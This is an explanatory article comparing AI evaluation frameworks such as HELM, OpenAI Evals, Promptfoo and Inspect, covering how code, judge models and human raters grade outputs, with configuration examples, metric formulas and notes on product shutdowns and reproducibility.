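# Evaluation frameworks that combine deterministic, model-graded and human scoring: HELM, OpenAI Evals and their successors

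## What an evaluation framework does, and where HELM and OpenAI Evals came from

An evaluation framework is software that runs an AI system on a set of test cases, grades its outputs and summarises the results. Developers use these frameworks to choose between models and to check whether a new prompt or model version has broken something. Researchers use them to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. Two of the best known are HELM, from Stanford University, and Evals, from OpenAI. Promptfoo, an open-source tool from a startup of the same name, and Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, are similar tools.

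In each of these frameworks, the user chooses the graders. A grader is whatever turns an output into a score or verdict, and it may be code, another AI model or a person. Many evaluations need more than one kind of grader because a good answer usually has to have several qualities, such as being correct, harmless and short. Each quality is a dimension, and code that measures length can't assess harmlessness. Users who mix graders have to work out how far to trust each one and whether it makes sense to combine all the scores into a single number.

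### One test case, from input to report

OpenAI's guide to its hosted Evals product gives an example in which a model has to sort IT support tickets into Hardware, Software or Other. One test case pairs the ticket "My monitor won't turn on!" with the label "Hardware", which a person has supplied as the right answer.

The framework first inserts the ticket into a prompt template that tells the model to respond with one of the three category words and nothing else. The model then generates an output, ideally the single word "Hardware". A grader named string_check compares the output with the label and scores the test case as a pass if the two match exactly, or a fail if they don't. The framework does the same for every other test case in the file and calculates the pass rate. This is a metric, meaning a number computed from grades over many test cases. Finally, the framework produces a report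 with a separate count of passes and failures for each grader that the developer has attached.

OpenAI's sample file has only three tickets. The other two come from a user who can't quit the text editor Vim and someone looking for restaurants in Cleveland. The sample report shows three passes, no failures and no errors. This is weak evidence, because a model that gets 70% of all tickets right will pass three randomly chosen ones about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

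Counting errors separately matters because a failure means that the model gave a wrong answer. An error means that the test did not run properly, which is no evidence about the model either way. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, an article for the technology site TechRepublic, points out that a test that never ran can be harder to notice than a bad answer, especially when the team's automated release checks still pass.

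### Code, models and people as graders

The string_check grader is deterministic code, so it always gives the same output the same score. It costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can see why an answer failed. But somebody has to specify in advance exactly what a right answer looks like. The ticket example makes this easy by requiring a one-word answer. If the model wrote "This is a hardware problem" instead, string_check would reject the answer, though a person would accept it. A looser rule that only requires the output to contain the word "hardware" would accept that answer, but it would also accept "This is not a hardware problem".

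Now suppose the company also wants the model to write the reply to the customer. One good reply tells the customer to check the power cable. Another asks whether the light on the front of the monitor is on. The two may share hardly any words, and no list of reference answers would cover all the good ones. Exact matching can't tell the company whether a reply is good, because it only checks whether two pieces of text are the same. The same problem arises with summaries, explanations and most other things that people now have language models write.

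To grade such a reply with a model, the framework sends the ticket, the reply and a rubric (written scoring criteria) to a second model and uses its answer as the grade. The rubric might require the reply to propose a sensible first check and to avoid blaming the customer. Model graders can score thousands of open-ended answers quickly and handle wording that nobody anticipated. But the same answer may get a different grade on a second run, a wrong grade looks as precise as a right one, and graders can have biases, such as favoring longer answers.

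The company can also have a support technician read the reply and rate it from 1 to 5. A human rating is about the most direct measure an evaluation can get of whether a reply would help a person. But human raters are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another, so teams often have them rate only a sample and use those ratings to check a cheaper grader. Evaluations that look fully automatic also depend on human judgment. For example, a person chose the label "Hardware" that string_check uses, so a mistake in that label can make the score wrong.

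### HELM

The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) at Stanford introduced HELM in November 2022. Nobody could properly compare language models at the time because each developer picked its own tests, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) set out to fix this. HELM organises its tests into scenarios, each a set of test cases that represents one use of a model, such as summarising news articles. Before HELM, the average model had results on just 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common.

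Even two results on the same test set might not be comparable. One developer might have trained its model further on the task, while another had only put a few examples in the prompt. Liang and colleagues found cases where the same model's accuracy on the same scenario ranged from 30% to 80% depending only on how it was prompted.

To fix this, they ran everything again under one set of conditions. They tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 scenarios, 16 of them core, using the same prompts for every model, each with five worked examples. This raised coverage of the core scenarios to 96.0%. It took 4,939 runs and about 17.4 million queries, with $38,001 in fees for commercial models and roughly 19,500 hours of graphics-processor time for the open ones. For the core scenarios, they measured accuracy alongside other qualities, such as toxicity and efficiency, wherever they could. They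 also released all the raw prompts and outputs so that outsiders could check the grading.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of standardisation has a drawback. A model that does badly with HELM's prompts may do well with others, and more elaborate prompting would certainly have produced stronger results for some models. They kept the prompts simple to encourage developers to build models that respond well to plain instructions. HELM scores therefore allow a fair comparison of models under one way of prompting, but they don't estimate the best a model can do.

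The Stanford group intended HELM to be a "living benchmark", with new scenarios, metrics and models added continuously. The software grew into a general framework, and the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists later evaluations that researchers ran on it, including ones for image generators, audio models and medical tasks.

### Two products called Evals

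OpenAI's first Evals was a code repository that dates from January 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects. In an early introduction, OpenAI described it as a framework for evaluating its own models, combined with a shared registry of ready-made benchmarks. OpenAI later extended it to whole systems built around a language model, including agents that use tools.

Stanford's researchers wanted HELM to put every model through the same tests, while OpenAI wanted developers to be able to build their own tests with as little code as possible. A developer downloads the repository and runs it from the command line. In the simplest case, a new test, which OpenAI calls an "eval", consists of a file of test cases and a short configuration file that points to it and to a matching grader, according to a guide to the framework from VIPS, a learning site for engineers.

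In 2024 OpenAI launched a second product under the same name, going by the date in FutureCIO's *OpenAI unveils new tools for building, deploying and optimising agents*. It is a hosted service that keeps the test cases, graders and results on OpenAI's platform, where developers manage them through a browser dashboard. OpenAI then added a programming interface (API) so that developers could create the same tests from their own software, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI releases Evals API for systematic prompt testing*. The ticket example comes from this hosted service.

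The repository and the hosted service share many conventions, and people mix them up. OpenAI can shut down the service, but anyone with a copy of the repository can keep using it as long as they have a model to run it on.

OpenAI was still expanding the service in October 2025, when it released AgentKit, a set of tools for building agents. Neowin's *OpenAI's new AgentKit makes building and deploying AI Agents easier* lists additions including datasets that combine automated graders with human annotations, grading of an agent's whole workflow, and support for other companies' models. Less than eight months later, OpenAI announced that it would close the service.

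### Where they stand in December 2026

HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers will fix significant bugs when they have time, and the code and leaderboards will stay available. Outsiders may still contribute notable models and scenarios to the code. But Stanford CRFM will add no new features to HELM and no new evaluations to its leaderboards, so the public rankings will fall further behind the models people use. It also warns that scenarios may break as outside companies change their interfaces or withdraw models, and advises users to test a scenario before relying on it.

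Two days after HELM's change of status, OpenAI announced the end of hosted Evals. Under the timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing evals were to become read-only from 31 October, and the dashboard and API were to shut down on 30 November. OpenAI did make the product read-only. In a June update to *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), OpenAI wrote that Evals would no longer be available from 30 November, and Gonzales, writing on 1 December, took the date from OpenAI's schedule. OpenAI probably kept to that date, but neither source confirms that the shutdown happened then.

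The shutdown notice covers the hosted product and its graders, but not the open-source repository. The repository looks dormant, though the evidence is thin. When Ecosyste.ms checked in May 2025, the latest code change was from 18 December 2024, and OpenAI had not archived the repository, which would have made it read-only. Enterprise DNA, an automatically compiled software directory, lists the last update as 14 April 2026, but such a date can reflect something much smaller than new code. Developers can probably keep using the repository, but OpenAI may not maintain it.

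OpenAI recommends that users of hosted Evals move to Promptfoo, which it agreed to buy three months before the shutdown notice. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy the company, subject to the usual closing conditions. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents, and to keep developing the open-source tool.

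This purchase raises an obvious worry, since developers can use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promise in their announcement, *Promptfoo joining OpenAI*, to keep supporting a wide range of providers and models. Because the tool is open source, outsiders could at least see if that changed and continue with their own copy.

The designs of HELM and OpenAI Evals have fared better than the products themselves. In its guide to moving from Evals to Promptfoo, OpenAI (2026) lists test data, prompts, models and scoring criteria as parts that the two share. Promptfoo calls graders "assertions" and keeps them in a configuration file that developers can store with their application's code. Inspect has the same basic parts and calls its graders "scorers". Other open-source frameworks, such as OpenCompass and EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness,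 continue HELM's work of running many models on the same tests.

Moving an existing evaluation still takes some care. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, cboisen described looking for a button to export an evaluation in Promptfoo's format and finding only a data file to download. Another user explained that such a file holds the results of a finished run. A team can compare those results with new ones, but it needs the prompts, test cases and assertions to rerun the evaluation. Under OpenAI's guide, developers rebuild the evaluation by hand. The company cautions that similarity scores may differ in the new system, and it advises developers to validate any grader they recreate, especially a model grader, before relying on it.

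An exact-match check is easy to reuse because its rule is the same wherever it runs. A model grader also depends on the model behind it, and OpenAI regularly retires old models. For instance, it plans to shut down the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. A team that uses that version as its grader will have to switch models, and it can't assume that a 4 out of 5 from the new grader means the same as a 4 from the old one.

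## How a framework attaches a grader to each metric

OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* gives an example in which developers need both code and a model grader to evaluate a system that summarises transcripts. On 1,000 transcripts held back for testing, the system should score at least 0.40 on ROUGE-L and at least 80% on coherence. ROUGE-L measures how much of the wording of a reference summary reappears in the new one, and code can calculate it. Coherence has no such formula, so the developers use G-Eval, a method in which a judge model (the model behind a model grader) rates each summary. The code and the judge model score the same outputs from the same test cases.

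HELM, OpenAI Evals, Promptfoo and Inspect all let the user choose a grader separately for each metric, and a model grader is one of several options. The frameworks differ in where the user makes this choice and in how much of it they record. Anyone repeating an evaluation a year later will need that record.

### HELM: a run specification

A HELM run tests one model on one scenario. The user starts it with a short line such as "med_qa:model=openai/gpt2". The part before the colon names a function in HELM's code (Stanford CRFM, *Run Entries*). That function builds a run specification, the full list of settings for the run.

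Stanford CRFM has published the specifications for an evaluation in which models from 2024 summarised calls to a call centre. HELM works through them in this order:

1. The scenario loads the test cases, which here are transcripts of calls.
2. The adapter turns up to 1,000 transcripts into prompts. It adds an instruction to summarise the call in under ten sentences and gives no worked examples. It also sets the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's output, to zero.
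3. HELM sends the prompts to the model and collects the summaries.
4. An annotator adds information to each summary, usually by asking a judge model. In this evaluation it supplies ratings from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, relevance and coherence.
5. The metrics turn the results into numbers. Three of the six metrics on the list are general-purpose code, and each of the other three reads one of the annotator's ratings.

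According to Stanford CRFM, HELM then saves the specification, every prompt and response, and the statistics for each test case and for the whole run.

Annotators seem to be a later addition. Stanford CRFM's *Code Structure*, an older guide with a warning that it may be out of date, describes a process that goes straight from the model's response to the metrics. Placing an annotator between the two lets it supply ratings for several metrics. HELM can also use human raters. Stanford CRFM's *Metrics* describes a metric for instruction following in which they can answer six questions about a response, such as how complete it is and whether all its facts are true. A similar metric for summaries is only a demonstration, and Stanford CRFM says it is not for production use.

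The call-centre specifications give the exact version of each tested model, such as the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 20 June 2024, but they don't identify the judge model or its rubric, because the annotator's list of settings is empty. Both must be in the annotator's code, so a reader who wants to know which model gave a summary 4 out of 5 has to find the right version of HELM and look there. A smaller problem is that the version of the main set of transcripts is set to "main", which normally means whatever is newest.

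In *MedHELM*, Stanford CRFM's medical extension of HELM, users define a new benchmark with a prompt, a data file and a short configuration file that lists its metrics. A metric can be exact_match, a word-overlap formula such as ROUGE, or jury_score, which uses one or more judge models. A jury_score entry must also include the judges' names and the file that contains their prompt. The first metric on the list becomes the main one on the leaderboard.

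Two demonstrations from Stanford CRFM show that users can't always swap one grader for another after setting up an evaluation. The exact-match demonstration asks yes-or-no questions about patients' notes. It tells the model to answer with a single token (a word or piece of a word), cuts off anything longer, and needs a data file with the right and wrong answers. The jury demonstration asks for a discharge summary of up to 120 words, allows 1,024 tokens, and has no reference answers, so exact_match would have nothing to compare the summaries against. Stanford CRFM's *Adding New Scenarios* also cautions that word-overlap metrics may be unsuitable for long outputs.

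The jury in the demonstration has only one member, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that also writes the summaries. This is fine for showing how the software works, but a real evaluation should probably use a different judge.

### OpenAI Evals: a registry file, then a list of criteria

In OpenAI's original repository, each test's entry in a registry file specifies its grader. OpenAI's tutorial uses 194 questions from Spider, a dataset in which models have to write SQL database queries. The registry entry points to the file of test cases and to a class, the framework code that runs and grades the test. Here the class is ModelBasedClassify, so a judge model does the grading, and the modelgraded_spec setting selects its prompt. For grading by code, a developer would instead choose one of the basic classes, which compare the output with a reference answer.

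Text comparison would be a poor choice for this test, since two queries can look different and still return the same data. But the entry carries a disclaimer that the framework never runs the SQL, and that the judge may reject correct queries or accept wrong ones. It would be better to run both queries and compare the results, as one of HELM's metrics for questions about health records does. Even when a framework makes model grading easy to select, users should check whether code could do the job.

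The registry entry doesn't identify the judge model either. The user specifies the models on the command line, and if they list only one, it both writes the answers and grades them. The command in OpenAI's tutorial lists only GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the same tutorial, OpenAI calls self-grading viable but recommends using a different model as the judge for the best results, and checking the judge's grades against human ones before running a test at scale.

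The hosted product replaced the class with a list called testing_criteria. Each item on the list is a grader with a type, a name and whatever fields that type needs. OpenAI's *Graders* and the equivalent guide from Microsoft, which offers four of the five types on its Foundry platform, describe them as follows:

- string_check compares the output with a reference text and returns 1 or 0.
- text_similarity uses a formula to calculate how close the two texts are.
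- score_model asks a judge model for a number within a range that the developer sets.
- label_model asks a judge model to choose from a fixed list of labels, and the developer specifies which labels count as a pass.
- python runs the developer's own code, which returns a number.

All five can use the same two sources. A placeholder that begins with "item" inserts part of the test case, such as a reference answer or a human-supplied label, and one that begins with "sample" inserts the model's output. A developer can therefore put a string_check and a score_model on the same list, and the framework will apply both to every output. OpenAI also put the judge's name in the grader itself, which makes this design more explicit than the repository's.

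A score_model grader needs a threshold as well as a judge to produce a pass or a fail. Microsoft notes that its version returns only a score if no threshold is set. With a threshold of 0.7, replies that score 0.71 and 1.0 both pass, so a developer who reads only the pass counts can't tell them apart.

### Promptfoo: assertions with a type and a metric name

A Promptfoo configuration file holds the prompts, models, test cases and assertions, which are Promptfoo's graders. Type is the only field every assertion requires. Promptfoo's *Assertions & metrics* lists more than forty types as deterministic, including exact matching, checks for valid JSON, limits on cost, and checks on which tools an agent used, and another 17 as model-assisted. The most general model-assisted type is llm-rubric, which gives a judge model a rubric in ordinary language. Two others, factuality and model-graded-closedqa,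 use grading methods from OpenAI Evals, so Promptfoo already included part of OpenAI's design before OpenAI agreed to buy it.

In Promptfoo, developers can put "not-" in front of an assertion type to reverse it. They can also set the judge model, replace the judge's prompt, and give the assertion a metric name. Promptfoo groups results by these names in its report.

The metric name is just a label, and several assertions can share it. In Promptfoo's example, a metric called Tone combines four assertions for a chatbot that should talk like a pirate. One checks that the output is exactly "Yarr", and another looks for the word "grub". A third measures similarity to "Ahoy, world", and the fourth uses a judge model to assess whether the text sounds like a pirate. The Tone score therefore mixes code and model grades, and a drop could come from any of the four assertions. A team that wants to know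 how far to trust its model grader should give that grader a separate metric name.

The boundary between deterministic and model-assisted grading is also unclear. Promptfoo treats similarity based on embeddings (lists of numbers that a model uses to represent meaning) as model-assisted, because a model has to produce the embeddings. Microsoft classifies its whole text_similarity grader as deterministic, though one of its options compares vectorised text in much the same way. Promptfoo also lists "webhook" as deterministic, although it sends the output to an outside service for a verdict and that service could use a language model.

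### Inspect: scorers, reducers and metrics

An evaluation in Inspect is a "task" with three main parts: a dataset of test cases, a solver that gets an answer from the model or agent, and one or more scorers that grade the answer. A scorer is a Python function that receives the finished output and the target answer and returns a score, optionally with an explanation. Inspect has ready-made scorers that match text and others that ask a judge model, and users can write their own.

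Each scorer comes with metrics that summarise its scores across test cases. For most built-in scorers, these are accuracy and its standard error, which estimates how much the accuracy would vary by chance with a different sample of test cases. Showing both by default is useful because it would remind readers how uncertain a pass rate is when the sample is as small as OpenAI's three support tickets.

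A reducer sits between the scorer and the metric. When a team runs every test case several times, as it should if the model's answers vary, the reducer combines the grades for each case into one score. Suppose an agent tries one task five times and passes three times. The default reducer takes the mean, so the task contributes 0.6 to the accuracy. Reducers that take the most common result or the best result both count the task as a full pass. The mean estimates how often the agent succeeds, while the best result only shows whether it can succeed at all, so readers need to know which reducer produced the published number.

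Inspect's model-graded scorers accept one judge model or a list of them. With a list, the grade is decided by vote. If the user doesn't choose a judge, Inspect uses the model under test. This default is convenient for a first trial because it needs no second model, but it is easy to forget when reporting results.

### One support reply, three graders

The company from the earlier example wants a model to answer its IT support tickets. Its software needs every reply in JSON, a structured format that programs can read, with one field for the category and another for the message to the customer. The company also cares about tone, and it trusts a judge model to rate most replies but wants a support technician to read one in twenty.

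The company first generates the replies and saves them. The technician reads the sample and marks the tone of each reply as good or bad. A Promptfoo configuration for one of the replies that the technician has read could look like this:

```yaml
prompts:
  - "{{reply}}"
providers:
  - echo
tests:
  - vars:
      ticket: "My monitor won't turn on!"
      reply: '{"category": "Hardware", "message": "Sorry to hear that. Is the power light on?"}'
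      human_tone: good
    assert:
      - type: is-json
        metric: format
      - type: llm-rubric
        value: "The message is polite and does not blame the customer."
        provider: openai:gpt-4.1-2025-04-14
        metric: tone_model
      - type: javascript
        value: context.vars.human_tone === 'good'
        metric: tone_human
        weight: 0
```

The "echo" provider returns the saved reply instead of generating a new one. Otherwise, the framework would attach the technician's rating to a reply the technician had never seen.

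The first assertion is pure code. It passes any valid JSON, even an empty object, unless the developer supplies a schema that lists the required fields. The second sends the reply and the rubric to a judge model. The date at the end of the model's name selects one fixed version. The third only copies the technician's verdict into the results.

The weight of zero on the last assertion keeps the human verdict out of the pass rate, though the human metric still appears in the report. By default, a Promptfoo test case must pass every assertion with a nonzero weight. Without the zero, replies in the technician's sample would have to pass three assertions and all the others only two, so the sampled replies would fail more often even if they were no worse.

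The other 95% of test cases have only the first two assertions. The company should compare the judge with the technician only on the sampled replies, because the overall tone_model score covers many replies that no one has read.

The same plan would work in the other frameworks with varying amounts of programming. In hosted Evals, a python grader could have checked the JSON, a label_model grader could have judged the tone, and a string_check grader could have read the technician's verdict from the test data. In Inspect, the company would write two small scorers and use a ready-made one for the tone. HELM would probably need the most work, because the company would have to add a metric for the JSON check and an annotator for the judge. That work makes sense for a shared benchmark but adds little to a one-off check of one company's replies.

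### How the designs compare

OpenAI's two products have separate rows here because they attach graders in different ways.

| Framework | Where the user chooses the grader | Grader types | Where human ratings enter | What it reports by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Metrics and annotators in a run specification | Code, judge models, judge panels, human raters | Some metrics can send questions to people | Statistics for each metric, per test case and for the whole run |
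| OpenAI Evals, repository | Class in a registry file | Code that compares text, judge models | People write reference answers and check the judge separately | Final accuracy and a log file |
| OpenAI Evals, hosted | List of testing criteria | string_check, text_similarity, score_model, label_model, python | Labels in the test data, annotations in datasets | Passes, failures and errors, with passes and failures for each grader |
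| Promptfoo | Assertions in a configuration file | Over 40 deterministic types and 17 model-assisted ones | Fields in the test data, as in the example above | Pass or fail for each test case, and a score for each named metric |
| Inspect | Scorers in a Python task | Text matching, judge models, custom code | Fields in the test data, read by a custom scorer | Accuracy and standard error for most built-in scorers |

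In most of these designs, somebody collects human ratings outside the framework and puts them in a file for the code to read. HELM's critique metrics are the main exception. Ratings collected separately are easy to leave out, because a configuration without them runs just as smoothly.

The frameworks also differ in how they handle grader failures, which the table doesn't cover. In OpenAI's hosted product, an output received a score of 0 if a score_model grader returned anything other than a number or if a python grader crashed. A good answer could therefore get the lowest possible score because of a bug in the grader, and users couldn't tell from the score alone whether the answer or the grader had failed. MedHELM ignores a judge's response if it isn't in the required format, so the average may include fewer judges than the configuration lists. It can also finish a run with the jury scores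 left blank if the user has no access to the hosted judges.

Promptfoo leaves test cases out of a metric's total if the model under test returned an error. If a developer uses a reversed assertion such as "not-factuality" to check that an output contradicts a statement, and the judge fails to answer, simply reversing the result would turn that failure into a pass. Promptfoo keeps it as a failure with a score of 0. This is safer than a false pass, but it still counts against a model whose output may have been correct. Before trusting a sudden drop in a score, a team can check a few of the failed cases to see whether the grader ran properly.

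### What configurable graders cost in reproducibility

A model-graded score can change even if the system under test stays the same, because it also depends on the judge model, the rubric, the judge's sampling settings and any instructions the framework adds around the rubric.

The best protection against silent changes is to pin the judge, which means selecting one fixed version by its full name. The name "o4-mini" may later point to a newer version, whereas "o4-mini-2025-04-16" always refers to the same one. OpenAI's guide to graders listed only nine permitted judge models, each by its dated name. But pinning works only as long as the company keeps the model running.

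OpenAI scheduled four of those nine judges (o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano) to shut down on 23 October 2026. A fifth, o3, was due to follow on 11 December, leaving at most four. These five include every reasoning model on the list, meaning every model that works through a problem at length before answering. The guide's sample code pins o4-mini, so a developer who copies it today will be requesting a judge that was due to shut down in October.

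OpenAI recommends a replacement for each retired model, but its replacements for the five judges are all from the GPT-5.6 family, and none is on the guide's list. The hosted product was closing anyway, so this matters mainly for teams that have to switch judges while rebuilding their graders elsewhere.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns force it to move faster. That gives teams time to run the old and new judges on the same saved outputs. Suppose the old judge passes 78% of a set of support replies and the new one passes 84% of the same replies. The six-point difference comes from the judges, but a team that switched without this comparison might credit it to a better support model. The team should also check how often the two judges give the same reply different verdicts, because averages can hide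 disagreements. If the judges disagree a lot, human ratings can show which is right more often.

The team can make this comparison only if it has kept its outputs. HELM saves every response by default. Promptfoo can run a file of assertions on a file of existing outputs, and Inspect can rescore the log of an old run. Once the old judge is unavailable, the team can still recalculate past results by grading the old outputs with the new judge, but it can no longer measure how the two judges differ on new outputs.

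Moving to another framework can change the scores even if the judge and rubric stay the same, because the judge may receive different instructions. OpenAI's score_model grader asked the judge for a list of reasoning steps along with the number, while Promptfoo puts the developer's rubric into its own prompt unless the developer replaces that prompt. This difference is a good reason to follow OpenAI's advice to validate recreated graders again before relying on them. OpenAI also tells users to switch off Promptfoo's cache for the first run so that they see fresh results.

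Code graders are much safer to move between platforms, but moving them can still cause problems. OpenAI describes the "like" operation in its string_check grader as a test of whether the output contains the reference text. Microsoft's string_check grader also has a "like" operation, but Microsoft describes it as a pattern match with wildcards. One of the descriptions may be loose, but if both are accurate, the same configuration could pass an answer on one platform and fail it on the other. OpenAI's text_similarity grader also has an option that compares embeddings from a particular OpenAI model, and that option, like a judge, works only while its model is available.

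A team can avoid retirement dates by using an open-weight judge, such as the Qwen model in MedHELM's demonstration. Anyone may download and run the files of an open-weight model, so the team can use the judge for as long as it keeps them, and outsiders can check the results with the same judge. The team has to provide the hardware, though, and may have to accept a weaker judge, since in OpenAI's experience model grading works best with the latest and most capable models. For a published benchmark that others will want to repeat for years, stability probably matters more than these drawbacks. A company that only wants to know whether this week's version is better than last week's can use a stronger hosted judge, as long as it grades both versions with the same one.

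## Deterministic graders: matching, similarity, execution and state checks

Deterministic graders don't depend on a judge model, so their scores are easy to reproduce. But if a grader's rule is wrong, repeating the evaluation won't reveal the problem, because every run uses the same rule.

### Exact and pattern matching

The string_check grader applied exact match to the support tickets, and Liang and colleagues use the same rule for HELM's multiple-choice scenarios. They use quasi-exact match for scenarios with short written answers, such as labelling a film review "Positive" or "Negative". Quasi-exact match first converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation, spaces and articles, so "The Eiffel Tower." matches "Eiffel tower".

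Exact matching requires a definition of "identical". A computer can store the é in "café" as one character or as an e followed by an accent. The two look the same on screen, but Promptfoo's equality check treats them as different unless the user turns on an option, according to its *Deterministic metrics*.

Pattern matching looks for something inside the output, such as a given phrase or any four digits in a row. Similarly, a JSON schema can require structured data to include, for example, a latitude field with a number between −90 and 90. But this only checks that the latitude is possible, so a model that gives Sydney's latitude for Paris will pass.

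Graders can use Levenshtein distance to allow for typos. It counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, so "kitten" is three edits away from "sitting". A limit of one edit lets "colour" match "color", but it also lets "1985" match "1986", so edit distance is a poor way to grade numbers.

### Word overlap

Token F1 gives partial credit. It takes the output and the reference, splits both into words and counts the words they share. Precision is the share of the output's words that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the output. F1 combines them:

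F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "the Eiffel Tower" and the model answers "Eiffel Tower in Paris". Without articles, the reference has two words and the answer has four, two of which match the reference. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67. Exact match scores the answer 0, even though it is correct.

HELM uses F1 for several question-answering scenarios. Unlike exact match, F1 gives partial credit, but it still measures word overlap rather than meaning. The answer "Not the Eiffel Tower" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.8, higher than the score of the correct answer above.

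ROUGE applies the same idea to longer texts, mainly summaries. ROUGE-N counts shared sequences of N words, and HELM uses ROUGE-2 for news summaries. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-S counts pairs of words that occur in the same order. Promptfoo compares three outputs with the reference "the quick brown fox", using single words for ROUGE-N:

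| Output | ROUGE-N | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| the quick brown fox | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the very quick brown fox | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| brown fox quick the | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The scrambled sentence gets a perfect ROUGE-N score because single-word overlap ignores order. ROUGE-2 would give it 0.33, since only one of its three word pairs, "brown fox", is in the reference. The R in ROUGE stands for "recall", but Promptfoo reports F1 scores, which also penalise extra words. ROUGE scores from two tools are comparable only if both calculate the same measure.

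BLEU, a metric designed for machine translation, is based on precision. For each sequence length from one to four words, it calculates the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference, then combines the four shares. It also penalizes short outputs, because otherwise a single correct word could have perfect precision.

BLEU can't reliably detect made-up information, although Promptfoo suggests using it for that purpose. If a summary changes "twice a day" to "ten times a day" in a long set of medical instructions, most of its word sequences still match the reference.

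### Running code, checking state and checking tool calls

When the output is a program, a grader can run it instead of checking its wording. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, draws its tasks from issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue description and the code from before the fix, and returns a patch, or set of edits.

The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterward, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both sets, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

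A state check grades an agent by inspecting the system it acted on after it finishes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, gives the example of an agent that tells a customer "Your flight has been booked". The grader checks whether the reservation is in the database, regardless of what the agent said. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, also checks that an order exists and not just that the confirmation page appeared. OSWorld, which tests agents on a whole computer, uses scripts to inspect files, settings and databases.

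Other graders check the log of the agent's tool calls. Promptfoo's tool-call-f1 compares the set of tools the agent used with the set the developer expected. If the developer expected a weather tool and a flight-booking tool, and the agent also used a search tool, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The test fails because the default threshold is 1.0. The grader compares only the tools' names, so an agent that books a flight to the wrong city can still score 1.0. Promptfoo has separate checks for the arguments and order of calls.

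### Measuring more than correctness

Code can also measure qualities other than correctness, the simplest being cost and response time. One HELM measure of gender bias counts male and female words across a model's outputs and calculates how far their shares are from an even split. Five male words and two female ones give a score of 0.21, on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 0.5. This measure is crude because some topics call for more of one than the other.

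Liang and colleagues also measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model calls 1,000 sentences toxic with a probability of 0.7 each, about 700 of them should be toxic. For each test case, the grader needs the model's answer, the probability the model gave it, and the correct answer. HELM sorts the test cases by probability and divides them into ten bins of equal size. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins:

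ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) × |pᵢ − aᵢ|

Here n is the number of test cases, nᵢ is the number in bin i, pᵢ is the model's average confidence in that bin, and aᵢ is its accuracy there. Suppose ten answers fall into two bins of five. In the first bin, the average confidence is 0.9 and three answers are right. In the second, the average confidence is 0.6 and four are right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25.

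The vertical bars turn negative gaps into positive ones. Without them, overconfidence in one bin would mostly cancel underconfidence in the other, and the result would be 0.05. Liang and colleagues include the bars in their general definition but omit them from the formula for finite data, probably by mistake.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. A model that guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE near 0. The method also requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial interfaces don't provide.

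To measure robustness, HELM alters each input in ways that shouldn't change the right answer, such as adding common misspellings. It then uses the model's worst result on each test case:

Robustness = (1/n) × Σᵢ minⱼ m(model(Tⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

In this formula, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its reference answer, Tⱼ is one of the alterations, and m is an ordinary grader such as exact match. Suppose a model answers eight of ten questions correctly, but gets three of those eight wrong when they contain a typo. Its accuracy is 0.8 and its robustness is 0.5. Robustness cannot exceed accuracy, because HELM counts the unaltered input as one of the versions. Adding alterations can lower the score but not raise it, so two robustness scores are comparable only if they use the same alterations.

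HELM also uses worst-case accuracy to measure fairness, with inputs altered, for example, from Standard American English to African American English. It doesn't apply either measure to summaries, because it is hard to specify how the right summary should change when the input does.

### Right answers that fail

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved randomness and could not be reproduced exactly. After fixes and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions), the score rose to 95%.

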